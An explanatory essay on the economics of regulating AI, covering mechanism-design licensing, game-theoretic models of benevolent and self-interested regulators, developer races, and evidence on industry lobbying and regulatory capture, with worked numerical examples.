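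Transparency about costs has the opposite effect on behaviour. A bad politician who expects voters to detect his pretence has less reason to hold back, so he steals more in his first term, but voters are then more likely to remove him. Voters gain only if selection matters more to them than discipline. In the model, only transparency about candidates' past records always helps, because it raises the share of good politicians who enter office.

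In Besley's approach, institutions can change the share of officials who are selfish, unlike in the worst-case argument about losses. An evaluator should therefore look at how an AI agency recruits and reappoints its inspectors, as well as at their powers.

### The public choice response

In *Best case, worst case, and the golden mean in political economy*, Boettke and Coyne (2009) introduce responses to Besley's book. They describe his position as a golden mean between the naive optimism of older welfare economics and the pessimism of Buchanan and Tullock, but most of the contributors they summarise doubt that it is workable.

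Randall Holcombe argues that politics will exclude principled politicians, because politicians form winning coalitions by trading favours and someone who will act only in the public interest has nothing to trade. Richard Wagner argues that markets control self-interested agents better than elections do, since politics has only a weak equivalent of profit and loss.

Two other contributors blame voters. Michael Munger points out that the middle voter usually earns less than the average income. If three people earn 20, 30 and 100, the average is 50, so the middle voter, who earns 30, gains from sharing all income equally, even if this reduces future growth. An honest politician who carries out voters' wishes will then redistribute income instead of promoting general welfare. Bryan Caplan argues that voters misunderstand their own interests, so politicians who answer to them may govern badly.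 He adds on Econlib (2008) that voters give politicians poor incentives, such as the same pay however well they do the job, and then complain about the results.

Caplan's objection is probably the most serious for AI oversight. Voters can tell whether a chatbot is useful more easily than whether an inspector has checked it properly, so they may reward politicians who appoint lenient inspectors. Holcombe's objection is weaker here, because inspectors do not need to build a coalition if their agency hires them by examination. It still applies to the politicians who write the agency's rules and approve its budget.

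Boettke and Coyne conclude that the golden mean is less practical than Besley suggests, and they have some sympathy for the older aim of designing institutions in which bad people do the least harm. These objections give an evaluator reason to expect fewer good officials, and in Besley and Smart's model, having fewer good officials strengthens the case for limits on government.

### Mechanism design

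Mechanism design combines the two approaches in another way. The designer starts with a goal, assumes that the people subject to the rules have private information and will act in their own interest, and looks for rules under which their choices still achieve that goal.

Suppose an AI agency wants developers with safe models to release them widely and developers with risky models to release them only to a small group of supervised customers. Each developer knows whether its model is safe, but the agency does not. A wide release earns a developer $100 million and a restricted one earns $60 million, so if the agency asks developers whether their models are safe, they will all say yes.

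The agency can instead attach a penalty of $500 million to the wide licence, payable if the model causes a serious incident. The chance of an incident is 2 percent for a safe model and 20 percent for a risky one. In millions of dollars, the developers' expected earnings are:

| | Says "safe" and gets the wide licence | Says "risky" and gets the restricted licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer with a safe model** | 100 − 0.02 × 500 = **90** | 60 |
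| **Developer with a risky model** | 100 − 0.20 × 500 = 0 | **60** |

Each developer now does best by telling the truth, so economists would call these rules incentive compatible. Any penalty between $200 million and $2 billion would work. A smaller one would give developers with risky models a reason to lie, and a larger one would deter developers with safe models from seeking the wide licence.

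The revelation principle shows that if any set of rules achieves the agency's goal, even an elaborate scheme with several rounds of tests and appeals, then so does a set under which developers just report what they know and do best by reporting it truthfully. The agency could ask each developer for its type and then carry out the steps a developer of that type would have chosen in the elaborate scheme. Lying would only make the agency choose the wrong steps on the developer's behalf.

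The principle lets the designer consider only truthful schemes, because if none of them achieves the goal, no other scheme will. Suppose developers can pay at most $150 million before going bankrupt. A developer with a risky model then expects 100 − 0.20 × 150 = 70 from lying, which is more than 60. If penalties after incidents are the agency's only tool, adding forms and hearings will not solve the problem. The agency would need better evidence about the models, or a rule requiring developers to insure themselves.

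### When an AI regulation can work on evidence alone

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies mechanism design to a regulator who cannot look inside a model and sees only a limited number of test results. The regulator wants every developer that meets a requirement to enter the market and every other developer to stay out.

Each developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which caps the developer's earnings according to how its model performs on the tests. The scheme must ensure that no developer that breaks the requirement can expect to recover its fee from any licence, and that every developer that meets the requirement can expect a profit from at least one.

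Ordinary pass-or-fail tests can violate the first condition because they sometimes pass bad models. In one of the experiments, the fee is 15 and a developer can earn at most 250. With a pass-or-fail test, a developer with a bad model would then gain by entering if the model's chance of passing by luck were above 15/250, or 6 percent. A test accurate enough for a scientific paper may therefore be too lenient for licensing if the market is valuable enough.

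Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a regulator can use licences to enforce a requirement in this way if and only if the set of failing test patterns is closed and convex. "Closed" means that if failing patterns come arbitrarily close to a pattern, that pattern must also fail. "Convex" means that any random mixture of failing models must also fail.

Many sensible requirements are not convex. Suppose a medical model has to be right more than 70 percent of the time for women and also for men. One model is right 90 percent of the time for women and 60 percent for men, and another has the opposite results. Both fail, but a developer that answers each question with one of the two models chosen at random is right 75 percent of the time for each group and passes without improving either model.

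No set of licences can admit a mixture that meets the requirement while excluding the two failing models it combines. The mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of the two models' expected earnings, so if the mixture can recover the fee, at least one of the failing models can too. The regulator must therefore admit a developer that fails, exclude one that passes, or change the requirement. Singh and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the groups' accuracy as one substitute. This makes the requirement enforceable, but it lets a high score for one group make up for a low score for the other, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Whether to accept this trade-off is a welfare judgement that does not follow from the theorem.

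Checklists raise the same difficulty. Each item may be enforceable alone, but a rule that fails a model for missing any item is usually not convex. Regulators who add requirements one at a time could therefore end up with a list they cannot enforce perfectly.

The team also tested its licences on image classifiers that label birds as land birds or water birds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The regulator wanted to keep out models that did this. The developer of a model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum of 250 as test results accumulated, while the developer of an ordinary model could not recover the fee of 15. In a fairness simulation, the licences kept out some developers that only just met the requirement.

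These experiments show that the licences can reward the right models, but not how companies would respond, because no company took part. The theory assumes that each developer maximises its expected profit and acts independently, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may dislike risk, make mistakes or coordinate. The licences also only remove the profit from entering with a bad model, and would not physically stop a developer from releasing one.

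### The designer's incentives

In Singh and colleagues' model, the regulator wants only to let in the right developers and keep out the rest. They list regulatory capture among the problems outside their framework, and warn that the framework's apparent rigour could lend support to regulations whose real obstacle is political. They also note that putting the burden of proof on developers may favour large companies, which can better afford it. A self-interested official who hoped to work for a large company might support the scheme for that reason.

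In the earlier licensing example, a self-interested official could undo the scheme without changing a word of it. Suppose industry persuades officials to waive the $500 million penalty after a share *w* of incidents. A developer with a risky model that claims to be safe now expects to earn:

100 − 0.20 × 500 × (1 − *w*) = 100*w*

Lying is more profitable than taking the restricted licence once *w* is above 0.6. If officials fear blame instead, they may raise the penalty above $2 billion, and developers with safe models will then give up wide releases. The rules are incentive compatible only if developers expect officials to apply them.

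The legislature could design a second set of rules to give officials the right incentives, for example by making every waived penalty public. That would require a model of what officials want, and Farrant and Paganelli's objection also applies, because the legislators may be selfish too. Some models of AI regulation include self-interested regulators, and their predictions can differ from those of models with benevolent regulators.

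## Models of AI regulation with benevolent and self-interested regulators

In some formal models of AI regulation, only companies pursue their own interests and the regulator does whatever is best for society, while in others the regulator is self-interested too. Comparing them shows which recommendations depend on a well-meaning regulator. The researchers assumed every payoff in these models rather than measuring them in real companies or agencies, so the numbers below illustrate how the arguments work and are not forecasts.

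### A benevolent regulator and an optimistic developer

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer that sells an AI system to many households over two periods. The system benefits its users but may harm everyone, including people who do not use it. The developer has no competitors, so it charges users the full value of the system. It bears little or none of the harm to others. The regulator maximises social welfare, which is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. Nobody knows how harmful the system is, but the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

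In an invented example, selling the system to everyone for one period earns the developer 100, which is also what the system is worth to users. If the system is harmful, it does 400 of damage to other people in that period. The regulator puts the chance that it is harmful at 40 percent, and the developer puts it at 10 percent. The regulator therefore values a full release at 100 − 0.4 × 400 = −60. An unregulated developer releases the system anyway, because it keeps the 100 and other people bear the damage.

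For this kind of problem, economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Under a tax on realised harm, the developer would pay 400 if the damage occurred. If it shared the regulator's estimate, it would expect to lose 60 from a full release and would hold back. But this developer expects to pay only 0.1 × 400 = 40, which leaves an expected profit of 60, so it goes ahead.

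Limited liability, which caps how much a company's owners can lose, makes this tax ineffective even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues model it by capping each period's tax at that period's sales. The developer then risks losing 100 instead of 400. Even if it puts the chance of harm at 40 percent, it expects to keep 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 60, so it releases the system.

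A tax on expected harm does better at this stage. The regulator charges 160 for a full release, whatever happens afterwards, and the developer gives up the release because sales would bring in only 100. The tax is harder to set when the developer can first test the system on a small group.

### What testing on a small group achieves

In the model, the developer can sell to some households in the first period, and the results may reveal how harmful the system is before anyone decides on a full release in the second. A larger test is more likely to reveal the truth but also does more harm. Suppose that a test on a share *m* of users reveals the truth with probability √*m*. By the regulator's estimate, the test itself costs society 60*m*. If it reveals the truth, there is a 60 percent chance that the system turns out to be safe, and a full release is then worth 100. Ignoring discounting, the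 test is worth:

60√*m* − 60*m*

The best test covers a quarter of users and is worth 15. Releasing the system to everyone at once and withdrawing it if it proves harmful is worth nothing, because the expected damage in the first period cancels out the value of the information. Never releasing it is also worth nothing.

Now suppose the regulator taxes expected harm at a rate of 160 for a full release, and drops the tax if the system proves safe. The test costs the developer 60*m*, the same as it costs society. But the developer thinks the system has a 90 percent chance of proving safe, so it maximises 90√*m* − 60*m* and tests on 56 percent of users.

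A first-period tax rate of 190 would bring this developer down to testing on 25 percent, but it would make a developer who shared the regulator's pessimism test on only 11 percent, so that developer should pay 160. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes. The regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and if it asks, optimistic developers will pretend to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

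Guerreiro and colleagues recommend controlling the number of users instead. The regulator limits the test to a quarter of users, then approves or forbids a full release based on the result. Every developer in the model wants to sell to at least that many people, so they all run a test of the right size without the regulator needing to know what they believe. Limited liability does not matter, because the policy does not rely on making anyone pay. If the regulator already expects a release to do more good than harm, it allows the release immediately.

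Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have tried this approach by adopting "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. The paper also cites Anthropic, which limited access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about the system's risks. In the paper's model, developers who would suffer from the harm themselves sometimes test voluntarily too, but they test on too many people.

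The policy depends on the regulator being able to reverse a release. If a developer publishes a system's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a regulator who later discovers a danger cannot withdraw the system. When release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

The 2026 version of the paper reaches the best outcome partly because it assumes that the developer has already designed the system. In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how innovative to make the system, and more innovative systems carried more uncertainty. They concluded that testing and approval would help society benefit from AI while limiting the damage, but would not guarantee the best outcome, because developers might choose the wrong level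 of innovation.

The welfare measure is also questionable because it uses the regulator's beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong even though the regulator is benevolent by assumption. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 10 percent, an immediate full release is worth 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 60 in the first period, while a test on a quarter of users is worth only 15.

### Regulators with payoffs of their own

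*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) gives regulators their own interests. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy others who are doing better rather than work out their best choice. Each encounter involves a user, a developer and a regulator. The user either trusts and adopts an AI system or does not. The developer either builds it safely, which costs extra, or cuts corners. The regulator either enforces the rules, which also costs extra, or is lax.

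The table uses values from the team's simulations, except for the user's loss of 2 from unsafe AI, which is invented. Safe AI is worth 4 to a user, a sale is worth 4 to a developer, and adoption brings the regulator 4 in funding. Safe development lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the regulator's payoff by another 0.5 and the developer's by 1.5.

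| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Strict | 4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Lax | 4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Strict | −2 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Lax | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Does not trust | Safe | Strict | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Does not trust | Safe | Lax | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
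| Does not trust | Unsafe | Strict | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Does not trust | Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator earns more by being lax, whatever developers and users do. Once regulators are lax, developers earn more by cutting corners, and users then do better by not adopting the AI. Everyone ends up in the last row with nothing, although the first row would give all three a good payoff. If users still benefited from unsafe AI, they would adopt it, and regulators would still be lax and developers unsafe.

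Heavier penalties do not help. Raising the penalty from 1.5 to 100 would make developers more afraid of strict regulators, but there would be no strict regulators to impose it, because a regulator receives the same 4 whether or not it does its job. Unless someone can tell diligent regulators from lax ones and treat them differently, diligence only adds to a regulator's costs.

### Two ways to reward diligence

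As one remedy, Alalawi and colleagues study a government reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a strict regulator that meets an unsafe developer earns 3 + 2 = 5, more than the 4 it would get by being lax. But when most developers are safe, regulators can collect few rewards, and being lax earns more. Regulators then become lax, more developers become unsafe, and the reward makes strictness worthwhile again. If all users keep trusting AI, these numbers imply that a third of developers are unsafe on average over the cycle.

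The reward also fails if AI is too risky for users. In the paper's simulations of finite populations, users who would lose from unsafe AI never adopt it. The paper lists trusting users, safe developers and lax regulators as stable together in one case, but this contradicts its own payoffs, since a developer facing lax regulators gains 0.5 by cutting corners.

The other remedy is to publish regulators' records, so that users can adopt AI only when a strict regulator oversees it. A lax regulator then gets no funding from these users, while a strict one gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Under strict regulators, developers earn 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe, so they choose safety, and users can trust them. However, even if all regulators are strict, more than a third of users must behave this way before the expected penalty exceeds the 0.5 cost of safe development.

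Strict enforcement also has to cost less than the funding it attracts. The paper also tests a cost of 5, at which a strict regulator loses 1 even when users reward it with 4 in funding. Users who adopt AI only under a strict regulator can then be worse off. If unsafe AI were still worth 2 to them, they would gain 2 by adopting it regardless of the regulator, but they get nothing if they insist on a strict one. An evaluator would need to know how the cost of strict enforcement compares with the funding it attracts, and the model assumes both figures.

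This remedy fits a private auditor better than a government agency. An auditor may lose business when users stop trusting it, but an agency with a fixed budget gets the same money whether or not anyone adopts AI. In the example, that agency would still save 0.5 by being lax. Careful users would influence it only if its budget or its officials' careers depended on its reputation.

Alalawi and colleagues measure how often each combination of choices occurs rather than welfare, and they treat safe AI that people trust as the goal. The second row has the highest total payoff, at 11.5 against 11 for the first row, because a lax regulator saves the cost of enforcement while developers are safe anyway. The model also leaves out harm to non-users, who get 0 even if developers are unsafe. A hospital patient cannot protect himself from someone else's AI system by refusing to use it.

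### Compliance on paper

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it, such as a bank. Both pursue their own interests. The paper represents the regulator as a set of fixed numbers rather than as a player. These numbers include the size of fines, the minimum amount of documentation and the strength of independent audits.

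The vendor decides how far to open its system to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its payoff is the income from the sale, minus the costs of both choices and the fines it expects. It can be fined only if harm occurs and there is evidence. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Its payoff is the system's value, minus the costs of installation and monitoring and its share of any harm. It can recover some of that loss if it has evidence.

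The vendor opens its system only as far as the rules require, because going further would cost money and make fines more likely. A deployer that would find it expensive to switch vendors cannot credibly threaten to leave, so evidence is less useful to it and it monitors less. The vendor then expects fewer fines and spends less on reducing harm. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirements but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

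In the numerical example, the probability of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and the best policy would eliminate it. When switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, the vendor lowers the probability only to 37 percent. Easier switching lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong audits lowers it to zero.

Burnat and Davidson define welfare as the system's value minus expected harm and the costs of documentation, mitigation and monitoring. They exclude fines, which only move money between parties. They prove that stronger independent audits raise welfare whenever the vendor is doing less to reduce harm than is optimal. The audits make the vendor do more, and the deployer can then spend less on monitoring. Easier switching does not always raise welfare, because the extra monitoring it encourages may cost more than the extra safety is worth.

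The result on audits ignores the cost of running them. If one harmful event counts as a loss of 1, society's total loss from expected harm, mitigation and monitoring is about 0.33 in the example with easier switching, and adding strong audits reduces it to about 0.18. The audits are therefore worth having only if they cost less than about 0.15.

The model's regulator is a set of fixed numbers, so it cannot be captured, but changing those numbers shows what capture would do. The example sets audit strength at 1, and about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm. The vendor would therefore start to cut back on safety if officials dropped more than 58 percent of the cases that audits produced. Burnat and Davidson accept that captured or merely ceremonial audits would achieve little.

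### A race among developers

The models above leave out races between developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the risk rises.

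With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose from building the technology. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs every firm 300. With a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, even a firm certain to win expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects 0.2 × 70 − 90 = −76 if it races. If it drops out and the others continue at the same risk, it expects −90. It therefore races, although every firm would be better off if none did. It would drop out only if doing so reduced the risk by more than about 4.7 percentage points.

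Giving firms more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. With few firms, more resources can make the technology safer, because each firm can afford to spend more on safety. With many firms, more resources make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few.

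Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can improve welfare in some circumstances, including mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments to go slower. Another is a public project that puts safety before speed, which could also encourage private firms to be more cautious. This assumes that the people running the project care more about safety than about winning. A government that wanted the prestige or military advantage of being first might instead act as another competitor and make the race more dangerous.

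### Replacing the benevolent regulator

The models differ in how they treat regulators and in how the researchers judge outcomes:

| Model | Actors with their own interests | Regulator or policymaker | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Developer and households | Maximises welfare, using its own estimate of the risk | Everyone's gains minus losses |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Users, developers and regulators | Seeks funding and avoids costs | How often people trust AI and developers make it safe |
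| Burnat and Davidson | Vendor and deployer | Applies fixed rules | Value minus harm and costs, except the cost of running audits |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Competing developers | Changes the conditions of the race | Welfare and the risk of catastrophe |

The case for testing and approval is the most sensitive to who the regulator is. A self-interested official with the power to approve releases might approve everything to please the developer, or refuse everything to avoid blame. The next table applies these possibilities to the example with the test on a quarter of users. It shows the total value over both periods, depending on the true chance that the system is harmful. Without a regulator, the developer keeps selling even if the system proves harmful. In both columns, the benevolent regulator believes that the chance of harm is 40 percent.

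| Regulator | True chance of harm is 40% | True chance of harm is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that approves everything | −120 | **120** |
| Benevolent, tests on a quarter of users | **15** | 60 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator's estimate of 40 percent is right, even an official who refuses everything is far better than no regulation, and achieves most of what a benevolent regulator would. A captured official produces the same outcome as no regulation, apart from the cost of the agency. If the developer's estimate of 10 percent is right, a benevolent regulator is worse than no regulation, because it usually withholds a system that was worth releasing. Whether to give an agency the power to approve systems therefore depends on the danger of the technology and the quality of the agency's estimates, as well as on its officials' motives.

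Models with benevolent regulators and models with self-interested ones both conclude that penalties may fail. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, this is because developers may be too optimistic or unable to pay. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, it is because regulators may not enforce the penalties. These problems call for different remedies. Giving a regulator the power to block releases deals with developers who are too optimistic or unable to pay, but it does not make a lax regulator enforce the rules.

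The claim that more competitors make the race riskier also holds when the regulator is self-interested, since it concerns how firms respond to one another. The policy conclusions drawn from it are less certain. A regulator who wanted to protect established companies might support mergers, which could still reduce the risk of catastrophe, but would have little reason to make those companies spend the resources they gained on safety.

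Publishing test results looks useful whether regulators are benevolent or self-interested. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, everyone sees the results, which affect the regulator's decision, what users will pay, and whether the developer still wants to sell. If officials were self-interested, publication would also let users and legislators see when an agency had approved a system that failed its test. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators become diligent only when users respond to this kind of information, so publication would achieve little if nobody acted on it.

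None of these four models combines a self-interested regulator with harm to people who do not use AI, and none compares officials who want larger budgets with officials who fear blame or hope for jobs in industry. They also do not treat the choice of institution as the result of politics. Sonin's *When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* does model the politics of AI regulation, with voters who may oppose AI-friendly reforms because they fear being made worse off.

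The models also do not rank company self-governance, a state agency and licensed private verifiers by a single welfare criterion. Their results cannot be combined into such a ranking, because the models measure success differently and their payoffs have no common scale.

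## Evidence on whether AI regulators serve the industry

In the earlier example with a developer, private verifiers and a state agency, the best institution depended partly on how often industry captured the agency. Nobody has measured how often this happens to AI regulators, most of which are too new to have a record. Researchers have instead studied how AI companies try to influence policy, which is easier to observe than capture itself.

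### Influence and capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for regulatory capture: the outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry's influence on policymakers. A rule that industry asked for is therefore not capture if it serves the public. Some influence is useful, because regulators need companies to explain how their systems work.

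By this definition, identifying capture requires a welfare criterion. Suppose a developer persuades a legislature to replace monthly audits with yearly ones. Two evaluators who agree on how this happened could still disagree on whether it was capture. One who thinks yearly audits are nearly as safe and much cheaper will say the developer gave good advice, while one who gives more weight to rare accidents will call it capture.

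Experts do disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals from 17 expert interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. A public choice economist who opposes an AI agency because they expect industry to capture it therefore also needs a view of what the agency should do.

### The public choice case against AI regulators

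The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation generally serves the industry it regulates. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this to AI, using the idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule protects four AI companies from competition and costs each of 100 million users $2 a year. If the companies share that $200 million equally, each gains $50 million a year and has good reason to lobby for the rule, but few users would organise to save $2.

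Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. These laws apply to everyone, so an industry has less opportunity to shape them in its own favor. However, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the threat of having to pay compensation does little to deter a developer that could not afford it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how capture could happen even if supporters of AI safety rules are sincere. In the example that gives the theory its name, Baptists wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because legal shops would be closed. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers.

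Advocates first convince lawmakers that AI is dangerous. The lawmakers know little about the technology, so they rely on industry experts to help write the rules. Large developers then steer the lawmakers towards requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. A $10 million safety report is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. Politicians risk little by agreeing, because voters see a safety law rather than a favour to industry.

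R Street thinks large developers have a strong motive to do this because they face so much competition. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025, *AI & Society*) also argues that safety rules offer enormous potential for capture. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, this is because the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and a few firms hold most of the power. Metcalf describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticises several proposals for preventing them. Other industries might also pressure a regulator. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the income of established groups such as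 lawyers and media companies.

These arguments give good reasons to expect attempts at capture, but they do not show how often the attempts succeed.

### Replies to the public choice case

R Street's alternative is "private ordering", in which companies, insurers and voluntary standards bodies make the rules. But a developer that would bend an agency's rules in its own favour would, by the principle of behavioural symmetry, do the same with rules it writes itself, without having to persuade any officials. R Street expects private bodies that approve unsafe models to lose credibility and then money. That threat, like the market pressure Zhang relies on, does little to protect people who are not customers.

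Capture can also make rules too weak, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this outcome. Their examples included exempting particular companies and moving legal duties from the companies that build models to those that use them. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars, since the cost already keeps most rivals out.

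The remedy for capture depends on whether large developers want strict or weak rules. Passing fewer rules frustrates developers that want strict rules to hurt their rivals, but it helps those that want weak ones. Self-interest could explain either preference, so an evaluator also needs to know whether a developer has more to lose from its competitors or from the cost of compliance.

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, noted that both large developers and their challengers were asking governments to intervene.

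Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts most of the public choice account of politics but concludes that governments may need to act early. As the AI industry grows, it gains money, employees and public sympathy, which help it deliver votes. A policymaker who waits will learn more about the technology but may lose the power to regulate it.

Suppose the right rule is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A legislature that acts now has an even chance of choosing the right rule, so acting now is worth 50. In five years it will know which rule is right, but industry may be strong enough to block that rule. If the chance that industry blocks it is 70 percent, waiting is worth 30 and the legislature should act now. If the chance is 30 percent, waiting is worth 70 and the legislature should wait.

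Callander suggests creating an agency for AI before the industry becomes powerful, or clearly assigning the job to an existing agency so that companies cannot seek out the friendliest one. He also suggests keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people or make popular products, because a company with wealth, many employees and popular products would be hard to oppose.

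Callander acknowledges that industry could capture a new agency. He also warns that the first companies in a market may lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach, which would discourage later companies from trying anything different. Early regulation could give the first companies that opportunity, so it is most attractive if a later legislature can correct the rules over the industry's objections. However, Callander's own argument implies that correcting them will become harder.

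### Interviews, news reports and lobbying figures

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. Each interview was anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives some of the results.

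| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | Fund research or supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or publicise favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
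| Influence through the media | Shape news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, speaking invitations or other benefits | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviews are useful here because much lobbying leaves no trace in public records or in the final text of a law. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where lawmakers are at a disadvantage. Another expert said that elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub.

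However, the counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The list may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through referrals, and they did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the developers' own account of their motives is missing. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The United States had hardly any such policy at the time, so their view is weak evidence of how the agencies and laws of 2026 will perform.

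News reports provide more cases but have similar limits. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) classified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

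Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say their study does not measure how common it is. According to the AI Accountability Lab, where several of the researchers work, the articles date from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Companies had unusually strong reasons to seek influence then, so the articles cannot show how common capture is at other times. An attempt to shape public debate also counts towards the 249 even if it changed no rule.

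Lobbying figures show that industry lobbies on AI far more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

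Companies and investors also spend on elections. Birhane and colleagues cite press reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Callander cites cryptocurrency companies as a precedent, and he says they became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

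These figures measure the industry's lobbying effort, not its results. A company might hire more lobbyists because they are succeeding or because a bill it dislikes is about to pass, and an industry that had fully captured its regulator might need very few. The 85 percent may also include companies that want opposite things, such as developers and the businesses that buy their models. To measure the effect of lobbying, researchers would need to compare similar proposals that attracted different amounts of it.

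### What companies tell regulators in public

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. Some scholars worry that this lets industry overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a problem they call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that commenters cited.

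The team found 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten federal agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These had attracted 13,698 comments. The team removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as duplicates and unreadable files, leaving 2,664. A language model then extracted the citations, and the team checked the results against comments they had marked by hand. About 80 percent of the citations the model extracted were correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of those it should have found.

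Companies do not appear to have overwhelmed regulators with evidence, since their comments contained less of it than those from most other groups. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, those from civil society groups 2.3 times, and those from government bodies 2.2 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

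Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. An evaluator who looked only at companies' own comments would therefore underestimate what industry submits.

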